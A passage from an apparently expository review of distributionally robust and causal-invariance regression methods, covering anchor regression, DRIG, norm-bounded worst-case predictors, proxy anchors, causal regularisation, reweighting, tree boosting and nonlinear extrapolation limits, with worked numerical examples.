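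Each target gene had three training sets, each containing the 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three covariate genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the cells came from suppression of the other two covariate genes, which the training set did not include, and the rest came from the same kind of suppression as in training. The strength of the shift was varied by using only the fraction $s$ of the suppressed cells whose activity was closest to the untreated average, with $s$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

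They compared their predictor with OLS, anchor regression, invariant causal prediction and DRIG, a relative of anchor regression that also uses variance shifts. They plotted the results as curves of mean squared error, with each point an average over 28 genes and three training sets.

| Share of unseen directions | Ranking | As the shift gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG best | Robust methods protect against the shift seen in training |
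| 33% to 100% | Worst-case robust predictor best, then OLS ahead of anchor regression and DRIG | Errors of the earlier invariance methods rise considerably, that of the worst-case robust predictor stays fairly stable |

The gap between the worst-case robust predictor and the others widened as the share of unseen directions grew. Anchor regression performed worse than OLS. This is consistent with the heart-rate example, where protecting against shifts in one direction increased the weight on covariates that had not shifted, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

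All three robust methods used $\gamma = 50$, and the new one used $C_{\ker} = 1$. The appendix lists no separate $\gamma'$, but the conference slides use the same strength for the seen and unseen terms, so $\gamma'$ was presumably also 50. With these settings, the predictor ignores the unseen directions unless the covariance in the exact threshold exceeds 50. The plotted errors are between about 0.1 and 0.5, so the covariance was almost certainly far smaller, and any $C_{\ker}$ above a few hundredths would probably have given the same predictor. The experiment therefore supports ignoring unseen directions when shifts are strong, but it hardly tests the choice of $C_{\ker}$ or the gradual transition below the threshold.

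A strength of 50 may also have given anchor regression less robustness than it gave the new method. The appendix weights each environment by its share of the data, and the 20 suppressed cells are under 0.2% of a training set. If anchor regression used these weights, it would have needed a $\gamma$ of about 535 to cover the training shift. At 50, its robustness set would extend only 0.3 times as far as that shift. The new method's penalty used a projection onto the seen direction, without these weights. Tuning anchor regression separately would make the comparison more informative.

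Selecting cells by their measured activity makes the shift depend on the noise. A suppressed cell close to the untreated average often has a high noise term, so varying $s$ does not vary the length of an additive shift that is independent of the noise. This makes it harder to connect the curves to $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, though the methods were tested on the same cells.

### How much depends on the norm bound

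The constant $C$ is the weakest premise. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang leave it to the user, who should choose it large enough that $\|\beta^*\| \le C$ with high probability. The user can rule out values below $\|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|$ from the training data, but cannot use the data to narrow the choice further, because the bound concerns the part of $\beta^*$ that the data do not determine.

The defence for assuming a bound on effect sizes is that some such assumption is unavoidable. If blood pressure could have an effect of any size, no predictor would have a finite worst-case risk under even a tiny shift in a new direction. A doctor who doubts that a ten-point rise in blood pressure could double a patient's risk already assumes a bound.

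The predictor also turns out to be fairly insensitive to errors in $C$. In the two-covariate example,

$$b_2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1 - C_{\ker}\gamma'}{1 + \gamma'}\Big) .$$

At $\gamma' = 1$, a modeller who assumes $C_{\ker} = 0$ uses $b_2 = 0.5$, and one who assumes $C_{\ker} = 1$ uses $b_2 = 0$. If $C_{\ker}$ is actually 0.5, both choices give 0.25 in the units of the table above, compared with 0.125 for the optimum and 1.25 for anchor regression. Even a modeller certain that blood pressure has no causal effect should shrink its weight, because a shift in blood pressure then changes the prediction but not the response.

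The guarantee is much more sensitive than the predictor. Beyond the threshold the predictor no longer depends on $C$, but the risk still contains the term $\gamma'C_{\ker}^2$, which quadruples when $C_{\ker}$ doubles. The predictor could therefore be safe for a hospital to use even if the risk quoted with it is badly wrong.

The bound's dependence on units and its equal treatment of all covariates deserve more scrutiny than its size. Measuring glucose in mg/dL instead of mmol/L divides its coefficient by about 18, so the same $C$ permits a much larger effect. Standardising the covariates makes the bound more sensible, but it still treats a plausible effect of one covariate the same as an implausible effect of another.

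The bound is also symmetric around zero, which is why the predictor gives no weight to unseen directions. Suppose we know from medicine that higher blood pressure does not make these patients healthier, so that $a$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The best second coefficient at $\gamma' = 4$ is then 0.25, the middle of the interval, and it stays there for stronger shifts. Giving the covariate no weight is therefore unnecessarily cautious when the sign of its effect is known.

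The assessment of anchor regression also depends on symmetry. At $\gamma' = 4$ and $a = -0.5$, its terms add up to 8, compared with 1 for the predictor that ignores blood pressure. At $a = 0.5$, the totals are 0 for anchor regression and 1 for the other predictor. Anchor regression is better whenever $a$ exceeds 0.375, because much of the association between blood pressure and illness is then causal and survives the shift. The worst-case analysis shows only that the training data cannot rule out a failure under new shifts, not that anchor regression usually fails under them.

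Knowing the causal graph can also narrow the set of models. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang note that partial transportability, a framework Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim proposed at the same time, also covers every model compatible with the data but starts from a known causal structure. If the graph has no arrow from heart rate to severity, then $a = 0$ and that covariate needs no norm bound.

### The linear restriction

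Kostin, Gnecco and Yang name linearity as the main limitation of their result. In a linear model, a small shift along glucose reveals the effect of glucose at every level, so what the data determine depends only on the directions of the shifts. In a nonlinear model, the range of the training data matters too. Suppose glucose in the training hospitals never exceeds 2 units, and severity rises by one unit per unit of glucose up to that point. Beyond it, severity might keep rising at the same rate or three times as fast, which would make severity 4 or 8 at a glucose level of 4. The training data do not determine which is correct, even though they include shifts along glucose.

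They expect the result to carry over to linear shifts in a few hidden variables that a nonlinear function maps to the covariates, and they list classification as another extension, but their paper proves neither. The theorem also requires shifts to act only on the covariates. If the hospitals also differ in nursing, anchor regression remains valid, but the projection of its limit onto the seen directions is no longer part of $\beta^*$, and the formula for $R_{\text{wc}}$ uses an incorrect $\beta^{\mathcal S}$.

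### Obtaining the missing information

New training data can help more than a better objective. In the two-covariate example, adding one more hospital with a different average blood pressure determines $a$, so $C$ is no longer needed. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang suggest using the theory to choose which environment to add, by computing the compatible model under which the current predictor performs worst and then collecting data that would test that model.

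Yang and colleagues create artificial environments by reweighting the training observations according to their predicted values, which requires no observed shift in any direction. However, this reweighting produces covariate shift, which differs from an additive shift when there is hidden confounding, so it cannot substitute for observed additive shifts. They therefore present their penalty as protection against a different class of shifts, to be combined with DRIG when several environments are available.

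A few outcomes from the test hospital may be enough to choose between candidate predictors. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with many labelled observations from the training environments and $n$ from the new one. They give two reasons why ordinary regression often outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks: the training environments usually do not identify the invariant covariates, and a model restricted to those covariates can predict poorly in the particular environment where it is used.

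The candidates are regressions on different subsets of the covariates, such as one with blood pressure and one without. Given enough old data and a limited change in the covariate distribution, an algorithm can match the best of $k$ candidates if that candidate's risk in the new environment is lower than the others' by at least the order of $\log k / n$, where $n$ is the number of new outcomes. If the difference is smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates, even with unlimited old data. Halving the difference therefore doubles the number of new outcomes needed.

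Kostin and colleagues show that strong shifts make these differences large in linear causal models. At $\gamma' = 4$, the two candidates in the example can differ in risk by as much as 7, and data from relatively few patients would be enough to detect a difference that large. When shifts are weak, choosing between the candidates takes many more patients, but a wrong choice also does less harm.

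## Extensions to variance shifts, unobserved anchors and nonlinear predictors

Two hospitals can have the same average blood pressure even if it varies much more among patients in one than in the other. With hospital labels as anchors, the anchor regression penalty depends only on each hospital's mean residual, so it does not detect blood pressure as a direction of shift. But the extra variation still shows how illness responds to changes in blood pressure, and a method that compares variances as well as means can use it.

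### Variance shifts

Shen and colleagues do this with DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. They choose a reference environment, labelled 0, and minimise

$$R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big),$$

where $R_e(b)$ is the risk of $b$ in environment $e$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives OLS on the reference environment alone, and $\gamma = 1$ gives OLS on the pooled data. A shift in either the mean or the variance of a covariate can raise the excess risk $R_e - R_0$, so the penalty reflects both.

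The premise they relax is invariant noise. Their linear model is

$$(I - B)\,(X_e^\top,\, Y_e)^\top = \varepsilon_e ,$$

where the matrix $B$ holds the effects of the covariates and the response on one another. Only $B$ has to stay the same. The noise $\varepsilon_e$ includes the shifts and the effects of hidden variables. Let $S_e = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_e\varepsilon_e^\top]$ and assume $S_0 \preceq S_e$ for every $e$, so that the reference environment has the least noise in every direction.

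The robustness set follows in a few lines. The residual of $b$ is $c_b^\top\varepsilon_e$, where $c_b$ is now the product of $(I-B)^{-\top}$ with the vector $(-b, 1)$. Hence $R_e(b) = c_b^\top S_e c_b$, and the objective equals

$$c_b^\top K_\gamma c_b, \qquad K_\gamma = S_0 + \gamma\sum_e w_e(S_e - S_0) .$$

A test environment with noise $v$ has risk $c_b^\top\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]c_b$. This risk is at most the objective whenever $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq K_\gamma$, and it equals the objective when $v$ is normally distributed with second-moment matrix $K_\gamma$. The objective is therefore exactly the robust risk over all $v$ that satisfy this bound.

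To compare this with anchor regression, suppose the noise does change only by an independent additive shift, with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $V_e$, and that the reference environment has no shift. The first version of the paper, in which Shen and colleagues considered only additive interventions, gives the two bounds on the second moment of the test shift:

$$\text{DRIG: } \gamma\sum_e w_e\big(V_e + \mu_e\mu_e^\top\big), \qquad \text{anchor regression: } \sum_e w_e\big(V_e + \gamma\,\mu_e\mu_e^\top\big) .$$

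In anchor regression, $\gamma$ multiplies only the mean shifts. Two environments differ by a single mean vector, so raising $\gamma$ extends the protection in only one direction, regardless of the number of covariates. The matrix $V_1$, however, can have full rank even with two environments. If all twenty covariates vary more in the second hospital, independently of one another, DRIG protects in all twenty directions. It also recovers the causal coefficient as $\gamma$ grows, provided that no shift acts on the response or the hidden variables. With mean shifts alone, this would require twenty shifted hospitals and a reference hospital.

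Suppose the second hospital in the one-covariate example has the same average glucose as the first, but extra glucose variation with variance 4. The anchor penalty is then zero for every coefficient, so anchor regression gives the pooled OLS coefficient, 1.5, at every positive $\gamma$. DRIG gives $1 + 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is 1.17 at $\gamma = 5$. Under a test shift with a second moment of 10, the risk is 6.00 for the anchor regression coefficient and 4.67 for this DRIG coefficient.

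Without variance shifts, DRIG and anchor regression coincide, but only if one measures all variables from the mean of the reference environment. In the original two-hospital example, the shifts are $-1$ and $+1$ around the overall mean, so both hospitals have the same second moments and the DRIG penalty vanishes. If one measures from the first hospital's mean instead, the shifts are 0 and 2, and their average square is 2 rather than 1. The same $\gamma$ then allows shifts with twice the second moment that anchor regression allows around the overall mean.

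Shen and colleagues illustrate the gain with one covariate, a causal coefficient of 2, noises of variance 1 with covariance 0.5, and a second environment whose shift has mean 0.5 and variance 1. The formulas give these values:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Risk without a shift | Risk at second moment 3.1 | Risk at second moment 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS on the reference | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
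| Pooled OLS | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison slightly overstates DRIG's advantage. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 21$ gives the same coefficient as DRIG with $\gamma = 5$, so the difference in the table comes from the scale of $\gamma$. With one covariate, DRIG has a real advantage only if the means do not differ, as in the glucose example. With several covariates, DRIG can add protection in directions where anchor regression cannot, whatever the choice of $\gamma$.

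In a second example, the second environment also shifts the response. The causal coefficient then no longer has constant risk, and the DRIG coefficient tends to 2.12 instead of 2 as $\gamma$ grows. For test shifts of the same kind, the risk increases with the second moment of the shift about 30% more slowly for this limit than for the causal coefficient.

The "invariant gradients" in the name refer to this limit. The gradient of the risk in environment $e$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[X_e(Y_e - X_e^\top b)]$. As $\gamma$ grows, DRIG selects the coefficients for which the average gradient over all environments equals the gradient in the reference environment. If several coefficient vectors satisfy this condition, it selects the one that predicts best in the reference environment.

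The set $K_\gamma$ also allows noise that is not the sum of the old noise and an independent shift, but this adds less than it seems to. For example, the insulin pump that holds everyone's glucose at the old average removes the correlation between the glucose and severity noise but leaves the variance of the severity noise unchanged. If the training environments shifted only glucose, the matrix that bounds $K_\gamma$ has this same severity variance, so any matrix below the bound with that variance must also have the same covariance between glucose and severity. The pump's noise has zero covariance, so it lies outside the set at every $\gamma$.

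In the first version of the paper, Shen and colleagues also change the shape of the set by replacing $\gamma$ with a matrix $\Gamma_x$ that rescales the covariates and a number $\gamma_y$ that rescales the response. This suits a test environment where some covariates vary far more than others, but it can move the predictor away from the causal coefficient. With a single covariate and shifts that act only on it, the penalty is smallest at $b = \gamma_y\beta^*/\Gamma_x$. Doubling the covariate's scale but not the response's therefore pulls the coefficient towards half its causal value. This is sensible if a faulty meter doubles the glucose readings, but not if glucose itself has risen.

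### Noisy measurements of the anchor

Sometimes the variable that drives the differences between environments is not in the data. Smoking habits and income, for example, affect both current health and later illness, and records often contain only rough indicators of them. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams, Peters and Sontag keep the linear model of anchor regression but drop the premise that the anchor $A$ is observed. They assume a proxy $W = \beta_W^\top A + \varepsilon_W$, with measurement noise independent of everything else, and use it in place of the anchor:

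$$\mathbb{E}[r_b^2] + (\gamma - 1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_W r_b)^2\big] .$$

For a single anchor with variance 1 and a proxy $W = A + \varepsilon_W$, the effect of the noise is easy to calculate. The noise does not correlate with the residual, so $\mathbb{E}[r_bW] = \mathbb{E}[r_bA]$, but it does increase $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Wr_b)^2\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r_bW]^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]} = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar_b)^2\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_W)} .$$

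The reliability $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. The modeller asks for strength $\gamma$ and gets $1 + (\gamma - 1)\rho$. In the two-hospital example with a planned strength of 5, this has the following consequences:

| Reliability $\rho$ | Strength obtained | Coefficient | Worst-case risk according to the objective | True worst-case risk at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
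| 1 | 5 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.40 | 4.20 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.59 | 3.82 | 5.07 |

The coefficient degrades only slightly until the proxy is very poor. The stated risk is a bigger problem because it falls as the true risk rises.

With several anchors, Oberst and colleagues show that the robustness set contains the anchor values $\nu$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\nu\nu^\top] \preceq \mathbb{E}[AA^\top] + (\gamma - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[AW^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[WW^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[WA^\top] .$$

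The last matrix need not be proportional to $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$, so noise can change the shape of the set as well as its size. For two independent anchors with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, $\gamma = 5$ gives strengths of 4.6 and 1.8. Raising the second strength to 5 requires $\gamma = 21$, which raises the first to 19. In a simulation by Oberst and colleagues, the poorly measured anchor shifted effects of the response and the well-measured anchor shifted its causes. The single-proxy method then gave more weight to the effects, because the noise made their shifts appear weaker than they were.

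In the one-anchor case, one could correct for the reliability if it were known, but the distribution of $(X, Y, W)$ does not determine it. In an example from Oberst and colleagues, $X$, $Y$ and $W$ are normal with variance 9, and the covariances are 3 between $X$ and $Y$, 1 between $X$ and $W$, and 2 between $Y$ and $W$. Every reliability $\rho$ from 0.06 to 1 is compatible with these values. At $\gamma = 6$ the proxy method gives a coefficient of 0.43, while the coefficient that minimises the intended worst-case risk is 0.43 if $\rho = 1$, 0.52 if $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.18 if $\rho = 0.06$.

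A second proxy $Z$ solves this problem if its noise is independent of the first proxy's noise. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with

$$\mathbb{E}[r_bW^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[ZW^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[Zr_b] .$$

When the anchor and both proxies are scalar, the numerator of the penalty is $\beta_W\beta_Z\,\mathbb{E}[r_bA]^2$ and the denominator is $\beta_W\beta_Z\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]$, so the unknown factor $\beta_W\beta_Z$ cancels and leaves the original anchor penalty. The noise variances do not affect the result because they appear in $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ but not in $\mathbb{E}[ZW]$. Two proxies recover the full guarantee at strength $\gamma$ when each has as many components as there are anchors and responds to every direction of the anchors.

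Two questionnaires about smoking may not meet the independence condition, since a patient who understates the habit on one will probably do so on the other. If the errors have covariance 0.5 and the anchor has variance 1, the denominator is 1.5 times too large, and a planned strength of 5 becomes about 3.7. Having one proxy for smoking and another for income doesn't help either, because together they form a single two-dimensional proxy, and neither can be used to estimate the other's noise.

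One proxy $W$ is enough to protect against unlimited shifts if it is correlated with every nonzero linear combination of the anchors $A$. The penalty for $W$ is then zero exactly when the penalty for $A$ is zero, however noisy the proxy is. Measurement error therefore matters at the intermediate penalty strengths that distinguish anchor regression from instrumental variables.

### Building in knowledge of the test shift

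Oberst and colleagues also relax the link between the robustness set and past variation. Their targeted version starts from an expected mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the anchors in the test environment. Let $\kappa_b$ be the coefficients from a linear regression of the residual $r_b$ on the anchors, and let $a$ be an intercept in the predictor. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_b^2] + \kappa_b^\top\big(\Sigma - \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\big)\kappa_b + (\kappa_b^\top\mu - a)^2 .$$

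The first two terms replace the training variation of the anchors with the expected test variation, and the last is the squared average error. The three terms add up to the exact risk in an environment with that mean and covariance. If $\Sigma = 0$, the shift is known exactly, and the method amounts to regressing $Y$ on $X$ and $A$ and plugging in the known value of $A$ at test time.

Suppose a modeller expects a shift of 4 in the two-hospital example, give or take a standard deviation of 1. The targeted predictor is about $1.67X - 2.67$. Ordinary anchor regression needs $\gamma = 17$ to cover the same second moment, and gives $1.11X$. Their risks are:

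| Predictor | The expected shift occurs | No shift occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3.67 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 17$ | 4.79 | 4.60 |

Simulations by Oberst and colleagues show the same trade-off, and the targeted version also had the lower average error in their air pollution application. When the anchors are unobserved, the analyst specifies the test mean and covariance of a proxy instead, and two proxies again recover the exact risk. The intercept accounts for most of the gain in the example and for most of the loss when the forecast of the shift is wrong.

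### Two environments without a causal model

DRIG requires a reference environment with less noise than the others in every direction. If glucose varies more in one hospital and blood pressure varies more in another, neither hospital can serve as the reference. In causal regularisation, Berarducci and colleagues drop this requirement, along with the linear structural model. They assume only that there are two environments with finite second moments and that the covariates vary in every direction in at least one of them.

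Let $G_\Delta$ be the difference between the two matrices $\mathbb{E}[X_eX_e^\top]$, and $Z_\Delta$ the difference between the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]$. If $\bar\beta$ solves $G_\Delta\bar\beta = Z_\Delta$, the difference between the two risks is a constant plus $(b-\bar\beta)^\top G_\Delta(b-\bar\beta)$. When each environment varies more in some direction, $G_\Delta$ has negative eigenvalues and this expression has no minimum. Berarducci and colleagues therefore replace the eigenvalues with their absolute values, which gives a matrix $G_\Delta^+$, and minimise

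$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(b) + R_2(b)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(b-\bar\beta)^\top G_\Delta^+\,(b-\bar\beta) .$$

Here pooled OLS corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, not to $\gamma = 1$. The objective equals the largest risk over all distributions whose second-moment matrix lies below the bound in the section on additive shifts. This follows because the risk of a linear predictor is a quadratic form defined by that matrix, and a normal distribution attains the bound.

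The robustness set can exclude a hospital whose data helped define it, however large $\gamma$ is. At $b = \bar\beta$ the penalty is zero, so the stated worst-case risk is the average of the two training risks at every $\gamma$. Suppose the second hospital has extra variation in glucose and extra response noise of variance 4. Then $\bar\beta = 1$ has risks of 5 and 9 in the two hospitals, but the stated worst case is 7, so the second hospital lies outside the set. This cannot happen under invariant noise, because $\bar\beta$ then has the same risk in both hospitals.

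As $\gamma$ grows, the estimator tends to $\bar\beta$. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this limit is the causal coefficient $\beta^*$ if $G_\Delta$ is invertible and two invariance conditions hold. First, the conditional mean of $Y$ given its direct causes must be linear and the same in all environments. Second, the vector $\mathbb{E}[X_e(Y_e - X_e^\top\beta^*)]$ must be the same in all environments. The first condition excludes most hidden confounding between a cause and the response. But the algebra uses only the second condition, which gives $G_\Delta\beta^* = Z_\Delta$ as in the section on additive shifts. If a structural equation already defines $\beta^*$, the limit is therefore still $\beta^*$ under confounding of the kind in the two-hospital example.

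A comparison of causal regularisation with anchor regression uses two environments in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The first environment shifts $X_1$ by a normal variable with mean 3 and variance 1, and the second shifts $X_2$ by a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1. Causal regularisation approached the causal coefficient, $(1, 0)$, but anchor regression with a binary environment label did not.

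The earlier model of glucose, severity and heart rate, with all effects equal to 1, shows why. In the first environment the means of glucose, heart rate and severity are 3, 3 and 3, and in the second they are 0, 1 and 0. Equal mean residuals require

$$3 - 3b_1 - 3b_2 = -b_2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 3b_1 + 2b_2 = 3 .$$

Every point on the line satisfies this equation, including the causal coefficient. Anchor regression chooses the point with the smallest variance within environments, which is $(0.75, 0.375)$ when the environments are equally large. The second moments give two equations, $10b_1 + 10b_2 = 10$ and $10b_1 + 8b_2 = 10$, whose only solution is $(1, 0)$.

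In this example, anchor regression can still predict better than the causal coefficient. With noise averaged over the two environments, the limit of anchor regression has a risk of about 0.63 for shifts in the direction of the mean contrast, compared with 1 for the causal coefficient. The causal coefficient becomes the better choice only if heart rate alone shifts by more than about 1.6.

Berarducci and colleagues also apply the method to two environments whose causal graphs and nonlinear response equations differ. The limit, about $(1.27, -0.19)$, has no causal interpretation. The guarantee over second moments still holds, but there is no mechanism from which to judge whether a third environment would satisfy the bound.

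### Synthetic environments from one sample

Yang and colleagues remove the need for observed environments altogether. They sort the training observations by predicted value and check whether the squared error is equally large at every level of the prediction. For a predictor $g$, which may be nonlinear, let $\sigma_g^2(q)$ be the mean squared error among patients whose prediction has rank $q$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The objective is

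$$R(g) + \lambda\int_0^1 \Psi_g(u)^2\,du, \qquad \Psi_g(u) = \int_0^u\big(\sigma_g^2(q) - R(g)\big)\,dq ,$$

where $R(g)$ is the ordinary risk. The penalty is zero exactly when the squared error has the same mean at every rank.

Suppose a risk score has a mean squared error of 2 for the half of patients with low predictions and 4 for the other half. Its risk is 3 and its penalty is $1/12$. In a hospital where three quarters of the patients have high predictions, the risk rises to 3.5. If the score had the same mean squared error in both groups, its risk would not change.

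Yang and colleagues prove that the objective equals a worst-case risk over such reweightings, minus a penalty that is larger when the weights change more sharply from one rank to the next. Some weights can be negative. The reweighted data then do not form a real population, and the objective is only an upper bound on the worst case over real populations. In the example, the equality holds over real populations at least up to $\lambda \approx 0.87$.

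Reweighting produces covariate shifts, not the additive shifts that anchor regression covers. If the data are normally distributed, the OLS residual is independent of the covariates, so OLS has constant error at every rank and the method returns OLS at every $\lambda$. In the one-covariate example, OLS for the unshifted hospital has a coefficient of 2, and an additive glucose shift of 4 raises the risk of this predictor from 3 to 19.

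The method can recover a causal prediction function from other distributions if the response noise is independent of that function's predictions and uncorrelated with every other predictor whose error is constant in this sense. OLS violates the second condition in the normal example. The robustness result requires neither condition and covers nonlinear predictors, because reweighting a sample adds no new covariate values.

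### Trees, ordered outcomes and augmented data

Additive shifts produce new covariate values, and the proof of the anchor regression theorem depends on how the residual behaves at those values. For a linear predictor, a shift $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large changes the mean residual by $\sqrt\gamma$ times as much. A nonlinear predictor need not follow this rule, so the mean residuals in training no longer determine those under a larger shift. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that one can minimise the DRIG objective over nonlinear predictors, but the robustness theorem does not follow.

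Anchor boosting, which Londschien and colleagues introduced for their intensive-care data, applies the anchor objective to an ensemble of decision trees. Let $r$ be the vector of current residuals and $\Pi$ the projection onto the anchors. The direction in which the objective falls fastest, as a function of the fitted values, is

$$r + (\gamma - 1)\,\Pi r .$$

With hospital labels, each patient's target for the next tree is their own residual plus $\gamma - 1$ times the mean residual of their hospital. A patient with a residual of 0.5 in a hospital with a mean residual of 1 has a target of 8.5 at $\gamma = 9$. Once the tree has split the patients into leaves, with $L$ the matrix of leaf indicators, the best leaf values $\theta$ solve

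$$L^\top\big(I + (\gamma-1)\Pi\big)L\,\theta = L^\top\big(r + (\gamma-1)\Pi r\big) .$$

The algorithm has to solve for the leaf values jointly, rather than separately as ordinary boosting with squared error can, because patients in different leaves contribute to the same hospital mean. It then adds a fraction of the tree to the ensemble and repeats.

A tree ensemble predicts a constant beyond the range of its training data. Suppose glucose in training lies between $-2$ and 2, severity equals glucose plus noise, and the ensemble has learned this relationship perfectly. Its mean residuals are zero, so the anchor penalty is zero and the objective implies the same risk under shifts of any size. In a hospital where everyone has a glucose of 5, the ensemble predicts 2, and the mean squared error increases by 9.

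A weaker guarantee holds for any predictor. If environment $e$ makes up a share $w_e$ of the training data, its squared mean residual is at most $1/w_e$ times the average squared mean residual in the penalty. When $\gamma \ge 1/w_e$, the objective therefore bounds that environment's squared mean residual plus the residual variance averaged over environments. This bound applies to the hospitals in the training data but not to larger shifts.

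*Distributional Anchor Regression* relaxes a different premise, that the outcome is a fully observed number for which squared error makes sense. Its model for an ordered or censored outcome is

$$P(Y \le y \mid X = x) = F\big(h(y) - x^\top b\big) ,$$

where $F$ is a fixed distribution function and $h$ an increasing function learned from the data. The objective adds to the negative log-likelihood a multiple of the mean squared projection of the residuals onto the anchors. Here a residual is the derivative of an observation's log-likelihood with respect to an extra intercept. In a normal model with variance 1, this is the usual residual. For death or survival in a logistic model, it is the outcome minus the predicted probability, up to sign. If a score predicts 7% mortality in a hospital where 10% die, the hospital's mean residual is 0.03. A censored observation also has a residual: in the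 normal model, a value known only to exceed its predicted mean counts as 0.80.

The penalty thus favours predictions that are right on average in every hospital, which is useful. However, it does not give an exact worst-case risk, because the difference between an outcome and a probability lies between $-1$ and 1, so it cannot keep growing in proportion to the shift. The paper therefore relies on simulations and an application to assess how far the robustness extends.

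*Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) uses the transformation behind anchor regression to create extra training data for neural networks. The method groups similar observations, uses the groups as anchors, and adds copies of the data transformed with several values of $\gamma$. The transformation preserves linear relationships but not curved ones. Suppose $y = x^2$ and a group contains the values $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. At $\gamma = 9$ the second observation moves to $x = 3.5$ with $y = 4.75$, whereas the correct value is 12.25. At $\gamma = 1.21$ it moves to $x = 1.6$ with $y \approx 2.38$, close to the correct 2.56. The method is therefore reasonable for small changes within small groups. Groups formed from the data are not external causes of variation, so the robustness theorem would not apply even to a linear model.

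Another approach keeps the predictor linear in transformed covariates, such as glucose and its square. Berarducci and colleagues allow this, and their worst-case identity still holds exactly, but the bound applies to the second moments of the transformed covariates. Ignoring noise, doubling a glucose shift multiplies the second moment of glucose by 4 and that of squared glucose by 16. The strength needed to cover a given shift therefore depends on the modeller's choice of transformations.

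### The limits of nonlinear extrapolation

The difficulty extends beyond these algorithms. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2022) study worst-case risk under interventions in nonlinear structural models. They prove that no method can guarantee good predictions under interventions that move the covariates outside the training support (the region where training covariates occur) if the function relating covariates to response can take any form there. Oberst and colleagues cite this work as showing the need for sufficient overlap between environments and strong restrictions on the class of models.

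Every predictor has infinite worst-case risk if the regression function is unrestricted outside the training support and test covariates can fall there. Let $f$ be a function that fits the training data, and let $k$ be a function that is zero on the training support and 1 in some region outside it. Then $f$ and $f + ck$ produce the same training distribution for every number $c$. In a test environment whose covariates all lie in that region, any predictor's error differs by $c$ between the two models, so its squared error is at least $c^2/4$ in one of them, even without noise. This bound has no upper limit because $c$ can be arbitrarily large.

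In the earlier example, where severity might be 4 or 8 at a glucose level of 4, this bound equals 4, and predicting 6 attains it. More hospitals with glucose below 2 would not reduce the bound.

The argument requires training data with a limited range. Normally distributed covariates have no such limit, so infinitely many observations would determine the function everywhere. But this helps little in a real study, where hardly any patients lie four standard deviations from the mean.

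Any guarantee outside the training range therefore requires an assumption about how the function continues. Christiansen and colleagues propose an estimator that assumes a linear continuation. A weaker assumption is that severity changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of glucose. At a distance $D$ beyond the training range, the true value then lies within $\ell D$ of its value at the edge. Predicting the edge value minimizes the worst-case error, and the squared error is then at most $\ell^2D^2$ before noise.

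This is constant extrapolation, which tree ensembles do automatically. It corresponds to giving unseen directions no weight in the linear model.

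## Estimation from finite samples and the choice of the strength parameter

The results so far assume that means and covariances are known. In practice, a modeller estimates them from $n$ patients in $m$ environments, which here are hospitals. Having more patients per hospital gives a more precise estimate of how far each hospital lies from the average, and including more hospitals gives a better picture of how hospitals differ in general. If the shifts are normal across hospitals, an estimate of their variance from ten hospitals has a standard error of about 47% of the true value, even with unlimited patients in each.

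The plug-in estimator replaces every expectation in the anchor objective with a sample average:

$$\hat b^\gamma = (\hat W_{XX} + \gamma\,\hat T_{XX})^{-1}(\hat W_{XY} + \gamma\,\hat T_{XY}) .$$

The estimator is the least squares fit on transformed data described earlier. With a fixed set of anchors, it converges to $b^\gamma$ as $n$ grows. Londschien proves that its error is approximately normal in large samples if fourth moments are finite. A larger $\gamma$ generally makes the estimate more variable, because the estimate then relies more on the differences between environments. In his earlier example with a normally distributed anchor, the variance multiplied by $n$ rises from 0.56 at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.92 at $\gamma = 5$, 1.53 at $\gamma = 20$ and 2 for two-stage least squares.

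### Many covariates and the finite-sample bound

With more covariates than patients, the plug-in estimator has no unique solution. Rothenhäusler and colleagues then add a lasso penalty and minimise

$$\|(I - \Pi)(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\Pi(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_k |b_k| .$$

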